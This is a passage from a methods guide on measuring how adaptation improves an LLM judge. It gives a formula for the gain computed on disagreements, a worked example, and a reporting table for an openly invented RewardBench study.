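To measure the effect of adaptation, it is better to sample disagreements at random than to choose the largest ones. If the adapted and unadapted versions disagree on a share d of new pairs, and the adapted version is right in a share w of those disagreements, its gain in accuracy is

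$$d\,(2w-1)$$

Suppose the two versions disagree on 240 of 2,000 new pairs, and human judges side with the adapted version 65% of the time. The gain is 0.12 × 0.30 = 3.6 points, and the judges have to label only those 240 pairs. An adjudicator that made random mistakes on 5.5% of them would reduce the measured gain to about 3.2 points. An adjudicator that shared a bias with one version could reverse the result, so people should check at least a random sample of its verdicts.

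### A completed reporting table

The table below reports the invented study in full. The bootstrap intervals are slightly wider than the earlier estimate because the bootstrap resamples the six versions of each coding problem together. With 128 labels, the new method gains eight points over the unadapted judge. The gain is 3.5 points when half the labels are wrong and four points when the examples come from another benchmark. Almost none of the improvement carries over to the second benchmark.

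| What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the new method use labels better than a prompt with examples, on the same open judge? |
| Test items | 2,000 RewardBench pairs in 1,430 groups; identifiers published |
| Adaptation examples | ten random draws from the other 985 pairs, the same for both methods; no group on both sides |
| Choice of settings | 20 settings per method, compared on another benchmark; no RewardBench labels |
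| Use of unlabelled test items | none; each pair scored alone |
| New method with 0, 8, 32 and 128 labels | 72.0, 73.0, 77.0, 80.0 |
| Examples in the prompt, same budgets | 72.0, 75.0, 76.5, 77.0 |
| New method's lead with 8 labels | −2.0 (95% interval −4.5 to 0.5) |
| Lead with 32 labels | 0.5 (−1.8 to 2.8) |
| Lead with 128 labels, the main comparison | 3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) |
| New method, half of the 128 labels flipped | 75.5 |
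| Length rule fitted to the 128 labels | 57.0 |
| New method, 128 examples from another benchmark | 76.0 |
| Second benchmark, before and after adaptation | 70.0, 70.5 (change of 0.5, −0.9 to 1.9) |
| Unreadable replies | at most 0.3% at any budget |
| Closed model, reported separately | 88.0 with no examples; 89.0 with the same 128 in its prompt |
| Conclusion | With 128 labels, the new method beats the prompt on RewardBench. The study does not show an advantage with 32 labels or fewer, or better judgement on other benchmarks. |
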